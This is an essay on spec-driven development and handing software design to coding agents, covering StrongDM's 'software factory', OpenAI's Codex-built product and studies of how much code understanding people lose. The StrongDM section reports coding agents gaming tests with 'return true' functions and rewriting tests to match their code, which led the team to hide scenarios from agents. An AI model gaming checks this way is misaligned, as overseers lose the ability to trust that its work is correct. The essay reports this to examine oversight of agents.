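Even a detailed specification leaves some decisions to the agent, as the rule about holding a slot for five minutes does. Böckeler used a tool called Tessl to generate code several times from one specification, and the results differed. Adding detail made them more consistent, but it reminded her how hard it is to write a complete and unambiguous specification. A detailed enough specification could take as long to write and check as the code.

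Supporters of this view can accept gaps if agents fill them with unimportant choices. But people have to notice a choice before they can judge whether it matters. None of the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed described a tool that presented alternative designs. Kasibatla and colleagues built Aporia to address the lack of such tools.

Agents may also depart from decisions that are in the specification. *From Prompt to Process* (2026), a comparison of six frameworks for directing agents, says Spec Kit's greatest weakness is that it depends on the agent interpreting the documents well. When Böckeler tried Spec Kit, the agent made notes on existing code, then mistook them for instructions and wrote the same code again. She was using models available in September 2025, but practitioners interviewed between May and September 2026 still reported agents doing things nobody had asked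 for.

*Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) reports that agents in large codebases are often "context blind", which leads them to violate the architecture or call functions that don't exist. Taghavi and Bhavani had agents consult the existing code at every stage and checked the resulting documents against it. Across 128 runs covering 32 features, a language model rated the quality only 0.15 points higher on a five-point scale with these changes.

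A specification that was once accurate can also go out of date. Suppose the figure is five minutes in the clinics' specification and ten in the code. The agent may have made a mistake, or the receptionists may have later asked for ten minutes without anyone updating the specification. An automated check can find the mismatch but can't determine which number is right. Urgent repairs make mismatches more likely, because teams often skip the specification. One practitioner told Agarwal and colleagues that there is no time for the whole procedure when a system in use needs fixing.

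### When approval becomes routine

People who approve whatever an agent proposes have not really kept the decision. Van Heesch and colleagues use the term "fly-by approval" for what happens when agents ask for confirmation so often that people agree without thinking, as they do with cookie notices. This is their interpretation of the discussion, and they did not measure how often people approve proposals this way.

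Spec-driven tools may encourage the habit because agents draft most of the specifications and tend to write too much. When Böckeler asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced four "user stories" (short descriptions of what a user wants) with sixteen conditions for accepting the result. Spec Kit gave her so many repetitive documents that she would rather have reviewed the code.

Most of the tool users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read specifications only partially or had other agents review them. People who read them in full usually worked in organisations where product managers and senior engineers took part in the review. In the public repositories, 98% of specification files had a single author, and bots wrote more than two-thirds of the comments on particular lines. Teams may have discussed the files elsewhere, but the repositories contain little evidence that a second person read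 them.

Reading only part of a specification can be sensible, since some of it is background for the agent. Leaving the whole review to agents is riskier, because it may mean that no person has decided what the system should do. If one agent misunderstands the request and writes the specification, the code and the tests, all three may be consistent and still wrong.

Teams can require approval only for critical decisions. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend that people write or approve the conditions for accepting the result, even if agents produce everything else. Most practitioners who set or checked these conditions, or reviewed the agent's tests, did not mention verification as a problem, although the study can't show that doing so prevented any defects. At the clinics, the conditions might fit on half a page, starting with the rule that two patients can never hold the same slot. Whoever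 writes that rule has to consider whether the clinics ever overbook on purpose, which is easy to miss when approving a long document.

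## The case for people setting goals and agents deciding the rest

A team that trusts half a page of acceptance conditions could leave the rest of the specification and the architecture to agents. People would say what the software is for and how they will judge it, then accept the result or send it back. For a clinic's booking software, the clinic manager would still have to decide whether two patients can ever hold the same appointment slot, but an agent would decide whether booking should be a separate service.

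Dan Shapiro, who has watched dozens of companies adopt AI for programming, puts this way of working at the top of a scale in *The Five Levels* (2026). He modelled the scale on the levels of driving automation that a US government agency created in 2013. It starts with "spicy autocomplete" and ends at Level 5, the Dark Factory. Stanford Law School's essay explains that the name comes from factories that keep the lights off because robots don't need to see. Shapiro found that each company moved through the levels in turn, but one company can work at several levels at once. For example, the clinics could let agents produce the staff rota unsupervised and still have someone read every line that touches patient records.

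Two teams working near the top of this scale published accounts of their methods in February 2026.

### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM sells software that controls employees' access to company systems. In July 2025 its chief technology officer, Justin McCarthy, and two colleagues formed a team to see how far they could get without writing code by hand. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) traces the idea to a version of Claude 3.5 from October 2024. He writes that earlier models' mistakes piled up over a long task until the program collapsed, whereas long runs with the new model began to build on correct work. The team made it a rule that people must not write or review code.

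They didn't get far until they added tests, and then the agents began to cheat. McCarthy's example is "return true", a line of code that can make a function return "yes" for every input. Suppose a test checks that a patient can book a free slot. A function that accepts every booking will pass, but it will also let several patients book the same slot. An agent could also rewrite the test to match its code, because both were in the same codebase.

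The team replaced many of its tests with scenarios, which follow a user from beginning to end. A scenario for the clinics might have a patient book an appointment, cancel it and book another. The team often keeps scenarios outside the codebase so that the coding agents can't see them. A language model judges each run, and the team calculates "satisfaction", the fraction of runs that would probably satisfy the user. If the clinics ran 50 scenarios 20 times each and the model approved 970 of the 1,000 runs, satisfaction would be 97%. McCarthy prefers a rate to a pass or fail because much of the team's software contains AI agents, whose behaviour varies. But someone still has to decide whether 97% is enough, and that depends on whether the 30 rejected runs involved late reminders or something more serious, such as double bookings.

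StrongDM's software connects to services from other companies, which limit how often a customer can call them, so the team had agents build working copies of six services, including Slack and Google Docs. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) describes a demonstration in which simulated employees introduced themselves in the copy of Slack before requesting access to other systems. As Willison understood it, the team gave an agent each service's public documentation and asked for a copy. One of the team's founders added that the agents aimed for full compatibility with the public software developers already use to connect to the real service. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour on these copies and can cause failures that would be dangerous in a live system.

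According to StrongDM's website, people still decide what the software should do, which scenarios it must handle and which constraints matter. They may decide little else. In StrongDM's *The Principles*, the starting description, or "seed", can be a few sentences, a screenshot or an existing codebase, and agents then work until the hidden scenarios pass and keep passing. A seed of a few sentences leaves agents to decide the architecture, the data model and most of the other choices in the booking request. Some of the team's own descriptions are much longer. It published Attractor, the coding agent at the centre of its factory, as three detailed specifications with no code, for other people's agents to build from. StrongDM's *Factory* also reserves "systems-level correction" for people, which presumably means repairing the process that produced bad code rather than the code itself.

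McCarthy's benchmark for a good factory is spending at least $1,000 a day on tokens for each engineer. Willison calculates that this is $20,000 a month and says he would find the method far less interesting at that price, because only a company with very profitable products could afford it. The team's choice of product also surprised him, since security software is the last thing he would expect anyone to build from unreviewed AI code.

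### OpenAI's Codex-built product

The OpenAI team that Böckeler discussed began with an empty repository in late August 2025. Lopopolo (2026), one of its engineers, reports in *Harness engineering* that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote everything in the repository, including the first AGENTS.md. After five months the repository held about a million lines of code, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. The team directing Codex began with three engineers and later grew to seven. The product, a desktop application, had hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some testers outside.

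Lopopolo estimates that this took a tenth of the time that writing the code by hand would have, although nobody built a second version to compare. But in Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, a podcast interview from April 2026, he said that for the first six weeks he was ten times slower than he would have been by hand. The early model couldn't put a whole feature together, so the engineers had it build smaller pieces and the tools it lacked.

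For a typical change, an engineer describes the task and Codex writes the code. Codex then reviews its own work, has other agents review it, and revises until they approve it. It can merge the change itself. People may review changes but don't have to, and by April they did most of their reviews after the merge. Lopopolo reads a sample of the code to see where agents do poorly, as he might if he led a department of 500 people.

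The team also had to adjust how agents reviewed code. At first, the agent that wrote the code gave in to every objection, and some changes never reached a final version. The team told the reviewing agents to favour merging, and told the writing agent that it could postpone or reject their comments. In effect, people decided how many flaws they would accept in exchange for speed.

They were much stricter about the product's structure. Each business area has six layers, from data types to screens, and connections between layers may run in only one direction. Each area reaches shared functions, such as login, through a single interface. Automated rules reject anything else. At the clinics, a rule like this could stop the booking page from reading the patient database directly. Inside the layers, Codex has a lot of freedom. For example, it must check the form of incoming data, but it can choose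 which library to use. Companies usually postpone this much structure until they have hundreds of engineers, but Lopopolo thinks teams working with agents need it early.

Agents also write the design history. For complex tasks, the repository contains a plan with a log of progress and decisions. The team first tried putting all its guidance in one large AGENTS.md, which went out of date and left the model less room for the task. The file is now about 100 lines long and points to other documents, and an agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code. The team keeps everything in the repository because, according to Lopopolo, Codex can't use what it can't read, including a design agreed in a chat. But this also means that people who want to know why the system works as it does will often be reading an agent's account.

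### The decisions people kept

Lopopolo and his colleagues decide what to work on next, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria and check the results. People also prepare each release and must approve a trial run of the application before users receive it. The team chose to impose the layers too, so it kept more of the architectural decisions than its slogan, "Humans steer. Agents execute", might suggest.

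People also supply what Lopopolo calls taste, usually by turning a complaint about one piece of code into a rule for all of it.

| Problem | Rule people gave the agents |
|---|---|
| An alert went off because a network request had no time limit | Every network request must have a time limit |
| Agents could guess the form of incoming data and build on the guess | Check data where it enters, or use a library that defines its form |
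| Agents could write their own versions of common functions | Prefer the shared versions |
| A newer model was less willing to wait for the application to build | The build must finish in under a minute |

Lopopolo told Codex how to fix the missing time limit and had it add the general rule to the team's reliability document. One of his interviewers objected that a permanent rule also covers exceptions that nobody considered. For example, a time limit on every request could cut off the clinics' nightly backup halfway through. Lopopolo answered that the team's instructions let agents push back, which relies on an agent to recognise the exception.

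Deciding when to ask a person raises a similar difficulty. Codex refers a matter to a person "only when judgment is required", but Codex has to work out when that is. An agent that sees nothing unusual about two patients sharing a slot won't ask the manager about it.

Lopopolo spends much of his time on work that is difficult and new. In the spring, he said that models couldn't turn an idea for a new product into a working prototype in one attempt, and that they needed the most help with the hardest restructuring of old code. He expected models to improve at both, and later models can finish much longer tasks. AI Engineer's *Ryan Lopopolo*, a conference profile, reports that he expects temporary scaffolding around agents to become unnecessary as models improve, but knowledge about the product to remain useful.

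### What went wrong, and what came next

The OpenAI team used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code. Codex copies the patterns it finds in a repository, including bad ones, so flaws spread. The team couldn't keep up by hand, so it wrote down its preferences as "golden principles". Agents now look for violations and propose small repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

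The engineers also struggled to keep track of their own product. Lopopolo told Latent Space that he had very often lost track of the state of the code. Somebody once replaced the tool that Codex used to operate the application, and he didn't know, because all he saw was that Codex worked better. The team holds a 45-minute meeting every day to share what has changed. That takes more than five hours of working time across seven people, so they evidently still think they need to understand part of the system.

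Lopopolo doesn't know whether the architecture will remain coherent over several years. He also warns that lessons from a project started from scratch may not apply to others. Böckeler suspects that many older codebases are too irregular for a harness like this to be worth adding. Lopopolo has heard from readers who gave his article to an agent and told it to reorganise their repositories to match. He called the results "wildly effective", but offered no measurements.

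OpenAI then reduced supervision further. In *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*, Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) report that most engineers could manage only three to five agents at once before they began forgetting which was doing what. Their system, Symphony, gives every open task on a team's task board its own agent. Some OpenAI teams merged six times as many pull requests within three weeks, though this count measures activity and is weak evidence of the changes' value. Symphony also lets a product manager or designer request a feature and receive a video of it working. Agents can add tasks when they notice a possible improvement, and people evaluate and schedule those tasks.

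The engineers gave up the chance to correct an agent partway through a task, and some results did not serve the task's purpose at all. They still work directly with Codex when a problem is ambiguous or needs expert judgement.

The security company Delinea completed its purchase of StrongDM on March 5, 2026, according to *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* (Ordman, 2026). Two weeks later Yubico (2026), which makes physical security keys, announced a joint product with Delinea for software factories and other work by agents. With this product, a specific person must use a key to approve a serious step, such as deploying a new version, before an agent takes it.

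The announcement is about the companies' products, so it doesn't show that StrongDM's own team added such a step. It does suggest that the new owner expects customers to want a record of a person's decision. A key can prove that someone was present and approved the release, but they may have understood very little about it.

### Scarce attention and cheap corrections

Lopopolo argues that people should leave more decisions to agents because human attention is the only truly scarce resource. His company can run as many agents as it is willing to pay for, but its engineers' time is limited. If agents have to wait for a person to approve every design, most of their speed is wasted.

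He also argues that, when agents produce code this quickly, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." His team lets changes through with few compulsory checks, which he says would be irresponsible in a team that produced code slowly. With Symphony, a reviewer who dislikes a change can discard all of it, and nobody minds because no one spent a week writing it. People then work out what misled the agent, fix that, and have it start again.

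This argument is strong as long as a mistake affects only code. OpenAI's team merges quickly but releases less often, and a person approves the trial run in between, so the team has time to find faults before users do. Lopopolo also confirmed that the application doesn't need the near-constant availability that infrastructure does. If an agent at the clinics could change the live booking system directly, a bad rule might send forty patients to the wrong building before anyone noticed.

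People can also step back more easily when they can state exactly what a correct result is. Mechanical Orchard's *The Software Dark Factory* describes how the company uses agents to replace old business software. People define the work at the start and accept it at the end, and agents do everything in between. They give the old and new systems the same inputs and compare the outputs, and any difference means the work is unfinished.

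The clinics could replace a twenty-year-old appointment program this way, though someone would have to say which of its quirks were mistakes. Online booking is harder because there is no earlier version to compare it with. Mechanical Orchard sells this service, so it has reason to praise it, but it accepts that some problems need a person's involvement during the work.

### Agents and compilers

Programmers have given up some understanding before. They once wrote instructions for particular machines, but most now write in languages such as Python and never look at the machine instructions their code is translated into. Haldar calls abstraction "a license to forget" in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*.

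Haldar uses this to answer Naur. A theory of a program has to fit in someone's head, so the programmer must be able to treat some parts as finished and stop thinking about them. Haldar argues that people need to understand the layer that matters for a decision well enough to make it. If agents are the next step up, the code may become another layer that most people can ignore.

But a compiler follows fixed rules that preserve the meaning a programming language gives each statement. Programmers can therefore ignore the machine's instructions and still know what their program should do, and they can show that a compiler is wrong when its output does something else. An instruction to an agent, such as "Let patients book appointments online", has no precisely defined meaning. When Böckeler had a tool generate code repeatedly from one specification, the results differed. Haldar accepts that people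 usually can't discard an agent's code and regenerate it with confidence, although he thinks they already can for some kinds of application.

More consistent agents would still differ from compilers in this way. Even if an agent turned the manager's sentence into exactly the same code every time, it would have decided what happens when two patients want the same slot, which a compiler never has to do. The manager might still not know what the agent had decided.

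Someone who favours delegation could reply that variation is harmless if every version passes the same scenarios. That is reasonable for behaviour the scenarios cover, but they may not cover enough. Agents can also help to write more precise specifications. For Symphony's specification, OpenAI had Codex describe a system that already worked. Another agent built a new system from the description, and another compared the two and corrected the description. They repeated this until the specification could be used to reproduce the original closely. A specification written this way is more like a compiler's input, but it can be written only after people and agents have settled the design by building the system once.

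People also trust compilers because many programmers have used them for years and reported their faults. Agent-written code often lacks that history. Lopopolo's team had Codex write replacements for some outside libraries, and he said it could replace a library of a couple of thousand lines in an afternoon. The new code fits the team's product, and agents can change it freely. But he agreed with his interviewer that confidence in the replacement starts again from zero.

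### When cognitive debt is worth taking on

Haldar objects to the word "debt" because it makes the lack of understanding sound like a mistake. People take out mortgages to live in a house decades before they could pay for it, and businesses borrow to grow. He has worked at startups that accepted messy code because they needed to find out quickly whether anyone wanted the product. He thinks a team can also sensibly accept a lack of understanding, as long as it knows the risks.

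His separate argument about abstraction is that cognitive debt, in Storey's sense, depends partly on how much people need to know. If agents can reliably repair the clinics' reminder service, people need to know less about it, and the debt shrinks without anyone learning anything. People can therefore forget some things without creating debt. Haldar's comparison with a mortgage applies to what people still need to know but have put off learning.

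Whether that loan is worthwhile depends partly on how long the software will last. A startup that abandons a prototype after a month never has to learn how it worked. The clinics may need their booking system for ten years, and will probably have to change it many times. A homebuyer can check how much they owe, but a software team may discover what it doesn't understand only when a simple change breaks something. If the decision turns out badly, patients may bear some of the loss.

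Haldar acknowledges the danger, drawing on *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper in which Lisanne Bainbridge examined people who supervised largely automatic industrial processes. The machines did the routine work, so people had little practice when they had to handle the rare, serious failures. Haldar thinks coding agents put programmers in the same position. The agents are good enough that people stop following the work closely, but not good enough to work unsupervised, and people lose the everyday tasks that used to teach them the system.

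This is a good reason not to ask people to watch agents all day, and it favours involving them at the beginning and end of the work instead. But that arrangement doesn't help the engineer who is called when bookings stop at two in the morning. At OpenAI, Codex also responds to such alerts, so on most nights an engineer might not need to get up. When Codex can't find the fault, though, the engineer may have to start with code that nobody on the team has read.

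## How much understanding people lose when an agent writes the code

In an emergency, an engineer will probably repair code they wrote faster than code nobody has read. Researchers have only recently begun to measure the difference. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reviewed a catalogue of 95 earlier experiments on understanding code and found none that had tested people on their own programs. There was little reason to run such tests, since people usually learned how a program worked by writing it.

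### Understanding a program just after building it

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a small web game, a version of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The other half used a chatbot that couldn't see their files and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write the program themselves or adapt the snippets. The experiment compares two kinds of AI help because participants who are assigned to work without AI often use it anyway.

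The agent users finished sooner and met more of the game's requirements. Both groups then answered 12 questions that a language model had tailored to each student's program. The researchers had not told the students to expect questions, and the students could see only the code included in a question.

| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these functions and page elements does your program contain? | 70% | 79% |
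| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen to the game if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

A student who guessed would score 50% on the second type of question, so the agent users barely recognised their own code. That may not matter much if they know what the code does. The gap on the third type is more worrying, because someone who doesn't know what code is for will struggle to repair it.

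The fourth type of question comes closest to testing what people need to know before they change a system, and the two groups scored almost the same on it. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that the agent users understood how the website behaved without understanding its code. The first explanation looks doubtful because the chatbot users did worse on these questions than on any other type. The second would strengthen the case for leaving the code to agents. But each student answered only three questions of this type, so the experiment could easily have missed a gap of ten percentage points.

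The students then had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button, this time all using only the chatbot. The former agent users did about as well as the others, which the researchers attribute to two effects that cancelled out. They estimate that starting with better code raised the agent users' scores by about 18 percentage points, and that understanding it less well lowered them by about 20. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse at extending them and still scored lower on the 12 questions. The chatbot users are therefore unlikely to have done better on the questions only because their unfinished programs produced easier ones.

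Comparing equally accurate programs isolates the effect of weaker understanding, but it leaves out the benefit of the agent's better code. A team that uses an agent gets both the better code and the weaker understanding, and in this experiment their effects roughly cancelled out. They may not in a large system. The agent users' main file here was about 125 lines long, short enough to read in full before adding a button.

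### Finding errors

Oertel and colleagues tested how well people find errors in code, a skill they need when software breaks. The 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers, and each received three small programming tasks, such as calculating an invoice. They wrote one program alone and one with a chatbot, and for the third task they only read the description. The experimenter then planted four errors in each program a participant had produced, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants then had to find the errors, which they hadn't known they would be asked to do.

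| | Written alone | Written with a chatbot | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to write the program | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

People missed 20% of the errors in the chatbot's code and 11.5% in code they had written themselves. They also took 20% less time to search their own code. Searching the chatbot's code took them thirty seconds longer, but the chatbot had saved them ten minutes of writing, so a programmer would have to return to the code about twenty times before losing the benefit. The missed errors matter more than the delay, because a single one in a booking system can send two patients to the same appointment.

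People also did much better with the chatbot's code than with code they had never seen. Writing prompts and fitting the answers into a program evidently taught them something about that code.

Part of the advantage of writing the code alone came from memory. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the chatbot's code. But people forget their own programs too, so the results might have been much closer if the researchers had repeated the search six months later. However, each program was a single function, and some participants expected the difference in understanding to grow with the size of the task.

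Most people seem to have some idea of what they don't understand. Of the 33 participants who rated their understanding, 12 rated it higher for the code they had written alone, 18 rated it the same for both and three rated it higher for the chatbot's code. Participants who rated their understanding higher also tended to find errors faster. The students in the game experiment judged themselves fairly accurately too, which is more encouraging than the misplaced confidence that Shaw and Nave found among people solving puzzles with a chatbot.

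People don't always close the gap in their understanding, even when they know about it. The students who used the agent admitted they understood less, but still preferred it. Ten of Oertel's participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially. One said, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

### Two studies that found no clear loss

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025, *Faster but Not Wiser*) had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines, first without AI and then with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The students passed an average of 7.2 out of 13 tests with Copilot and 4.2 without it. Their scores on questions about the codebase were 48% with Copilot and 52% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

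The students got much more done with Copilot and understood the application about as well, but this result may hide some loss of understanding. By the time they used Copilot, they had already worked in the same codebase for up to half an hour and answered one set of questions about it, so they should have scored higher the second time, and they didn't. The students who passed the most tests with Copilot were also no more likely to understand the code, so a manager could not have told from the finished work who understood it.

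The other study, *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), used a larger program, an online shop with about 250 files. The 21 students first had to add user registration. Some could use ChatGPT, and the others had only ordinary web searches. Everyone then did a similar task, adding a login feature, with no outside help. After each task they sketched the system's architecture and answered questions about the code. Oertel and colleagues summarise the result as no major difference in comprehension between the groups.

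The averages combined very different people. Alakmeh and colleagues describe "self-sufficient" developers, who understood the system and could plan and write a change themselves. "Understanding-gated" developers understood the ideas and made their own plans, but needed AI to carry them out. "AI-steered" developers finished quickly with ChatGPT, but understood little of the result and struggled when they had to work alone.

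The researchers defined these types after studying the same 21 people, so they can't tell whether relying on AI weakened anyone's understanding. Students who were weaker to begin with may have relied on it more. Both studies are also small enough to miss a moderate difference.

### Learning something new

Losing the chance to learn a general skill could do more damage than failing to understand one program, because it affects every later program. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether using AI hinders such learning. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes for two short tasks. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

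The programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%, according to the summary published by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors. People with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. However, all of them completed the second task, while four people without the assistant ran out of time.

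Shen and Tamkin think people learned from their mistakes. A typical participant without the assistant ran into three errors, compared with one for those who had it. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio runs several jobs together, so the programmer had to learn how that worked to fix the program.

The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with the assistant by how they had used it.

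| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions during the first task, then had it write the second | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
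| Had it check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The groups are tiny, and the highest-scoring one has only two people. Still, 12 of these 24 people learned about as much as those who had no assistant, or more, and five of the 12 had the assistant write code for them. The people who kept sending their errors back to the assistant learned the least and took the longest.

People who retyped the generated code scored about the same as people who pasted it, so effort helps only if it goes into working out what the code does.

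### Habits that go with understanding

All of these people used chatbots or older assistants. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) watched ten experienced developers use a more recent agent, Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6, on an unfamiliar 67,000-line application. The developers spent up to two and a quarter hours adding a series of screens for setting up golf tournaments, then explained what they had done and how their code worked.

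One of them passed 112 of the 136 tests and scored zero out of 14 for understanding. "I didn't really look at any files," this developer said. Four others passed almost as many tests, 104.5 on average, and scored 10.8 for understanding.

These four spent only 1.5% of their time looking at code. They watched the agent work for about a quarter of the session, ran tests and tried out the application. They were also the most likely to tell the agent what would count as finished. This supports the view that people can understand a change without reading most of its code, although the understanding scores covered only the first two of the six tasks. The developers could also watch the agent open and edit files as it worked, unlike someone who delegates a job and returns an hour later.

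In the other experiments, people who understood more had similar habits. In the game experiment, students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time scored 78% on the 12 questions, compared with 62% for those who let edits through automatically by sending the next prompt without reviewing the last result. Students who first worked out what the game's requirements meant in technical terms scored 74%, compared with 65% for those who pasted the requirements into the prompt. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment with planted errors, people who copied more of the task description into their prompts took longer to find each error, as did people who kept more of the chatbot's code. Those who did both were slower still.

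Reading what the AI produces is not enough to understand the code. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, the students who understood less spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's responses, compared with 8% for the others. The students who understood more returned to the code about 11 times on average after changing it, while the others did so about twice. In *Beyond the Prompt*, the four developers who spent the most time reviewing the agent's changes were below average on both tests and understanding. They often asked the agent to check its own work and did little testing themselves.

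At the clinics, a programmer with good habits might decide what should happen when two patients want the same slot, tell the agent, and then test the result by opening the booking page in two browser windows. One with bad habits would paste in the manager's sentence and ask the agent whether everything worked, and might still end up with the same code.

None of the researchers assigned people to these habits, so the habits may reflect ability rather than cause understanding. The students who accepted edits file by file had also done better on a web programming quiz before they started. Even they understood their programs less well than the average chatbot user.

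Older research gives some reason to think that habits matter in themselves. Oertel and colleagues describe three experiments by Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, each with 172 people, in which those who handed off part of a memory task to a tool performed better at first but remembered less afterwards. The loss almost vanished when people knew that a memory test was coming, even if they had to use the tool. If code works the same way, a team could protect much of its understanding by having people explain each change to a colleague, as Storey recommends. The coding experiments would then also exaggerate the loss at work, because only 16% of the students who built the game expected to extend it later, while a professional programmer usually knows that somebody will have to.

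### From an hour to a career

The experiments lasted a few hours at most, and none of them measured cognitive debt in Storey's sense, because they tested individuals instead of teams. Two colleagues who know different halves of a system may be able to repair it together, while two who know the same half may not, even though both pairs could get the same test scores.

Most of the models were also old by the end of 2026. Newer agents make fewer errors, which removes some of the chances people had to learn. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than the chatbot in their study did, because people have even less to do. Oertel and colleagues point out that better models could produce code closer to what programmers expect, which would make it easier to understand.

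Most evidence from working programmers is self-reported. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers reported learning fewer programming languages, or learning them more superficially, when AI writes the code. They also reported getting better at designing architecture and directing agents. Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer needed to ask senior colleagues how to write something or which library to use. They still asked about project conventions, business rules and architecture.

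People would need roughly this division of knowledge if they decided the architecture and agents wrote the code. But today's senior developers learned architecture over years of writing code and seeing their designs fail. Surveys can't show whether someone can learn it without that experience.

Some developers say AI has helped them learn. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft. About 37% described using AI to do work that had been beyond their reach, and developers reported picking up new skills. A programmer at the clinics who had never built a login page may well learn more by building one with an agent than by leaving the job to a colleague. But in an eight-month project, DORA, Google's research programme on software development, found that students worried about relying on AI too much and set their own limits on how they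 used it.

Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, used activity records rather than self-reports to follow 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Nothing stops users from using AI on the site, so Yao also checked which of them reached two international competitions that supervise entrants in person and forbid AI. Two people can submit equally good AI-assisted solutions online even if one uses AI to practise better and the other uses it to avoid practising. Yao says the records are consistent with supervised qualifying rounds admitting the first person and excluding the second.

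This is a much longer period than any of the experiments covered, but solving competition puzzles is unlike maintaining a large system for years. Employers also rarely have anything like a supervised contest. They see the finished code, which may look the same from both people.

*Faster but Not Wiser* cites a 2025 project-level study by He and colleagues of teams that adopted an AI coding tool. The teams worked faster for only the first two months, but their code remained more complex. This is consistent with a loss of understanding, but complex code can also slow down people who understand it, and the study measured the code rather than what anyone knew about it.

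### Rebuilding understanding later

Losing understanding matters less if people can get it back when they need it. Goedecke rebuilds an understanding of codebases whose authors have left, and programmers can now ask an agent questions about the code as they explore it.

People can learn a lot about a small piece of code in minutes. Oertel's participants found two-thirds of the planted errors in programs they had never seen, with only a description to help them and an average of about four minutes to search. But about 13% of the places they marked in unfamiliar code contained no planted error, compared with 3% in code they had written with the chatbot. An engineer who wrongly blames working code during an emergency may break it while trying to fix it.

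There is less evidence about explanations from AI, and it is mixed. The two people who did best on the Trio quiz had the assistant write the code first and asked about it afterwards, so a person who starts by delegating can evidently catch up within the same half hour. But the six students in the game experiment who asked the agent to explain their project scored 64% on the comprehension questions, no better than those who pasted in the requirements. Ten of the 15 students in *Faster but Not Wiser* said Copilot hadn't helped them understand the application. Most had used it to produce code and hadn't asked for much explanation. Some who did want explanations found that Copilot's covered mainly the lines it was changing and left out how they fitted into the rest.

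A different kind of explanation might work better. Oertel and colleagues mention an experiment by Chou and colleagues in which 16 developers used a tool that drew an agent's project as a diagram of connected parts. The tool shifted their understanding towards the relationships between components, which an engineer would need to understand if the clinics' booking service stopped receiving patient records. Aporia, a tool by Kasibatla and colleagues, shows the programmer design choices before the agent has settled them.

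None of these researchers waited several months and then compared people repairing agent-written code with an agent's help to people repairing code they had written themselves. That experiment would be much closer to the engineer's situation at two in the morning. The result would probably depend on what the engineer needed to find out. An agent can read the clinics' code and report within seconds that a slot stays reserved for five minutes. But if nobody wrote down why, it can't tell the engineer whether the receptionists asked for five minutes or another agent picked the number.

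## How well agents design, and how early choices shape later code

Who picked the five-minute limit matters less if agents usually make good choices. But people can't easily judge a design on the day an agent delivers it, because software can pass every test and still be awkward to change. *Using AI agents in long-lived software projects*, written by a developer who works on systems that last for decades, argues that people measure the wrong thing when they celebrate an agent for building a whole application from one prompt. Most of the work on the clinics' booking system, for example, will be changes to existing code.

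### What agents choose when nobody else does

Agents can shape a system's architecture without anyone noticing. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) surveyed six coding tools in *Architecture Without Architects* to find out how. Different models structure code differently, so picking a model is partly a design choice. When an agent divides a job among several sub-agents, the division affects the boundaries between parts of the program. An agent given no rules falls back on patterns from its training data. Templates come with a framework, a database and a login system, and the tool influences how the program connects to outside services. Bolt.new, Lovable and v0, which build web applications from a description, all use the same three web technologies by default.

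Konrad and colleagues also had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot three times. The first version answered questions from a list and took 141 lines of code. The second had to return answers in a fixed data format and took 472 lines, because it needed code to check the format, retry after a failure and fall back on a standard reply. The third could search a knowledge base, look up accounts and pass the customer to a person, which took 827 lines and a database.

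The three prompts asked for different features, so it isn't surprising that the programs differed in size, although Konrad and colleagues describe the prompts as one task in three wordings. The example is more useful as a warning about short requests. If the clinic manager adds "and let patients ask about their appointments", the system needs a safe way to search patient records, even though the manager didn't ask for one. Konrad and colleagues suggest listing such consequences, including new ways the program could fail, before the agent writes any code.

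### Extending their own code

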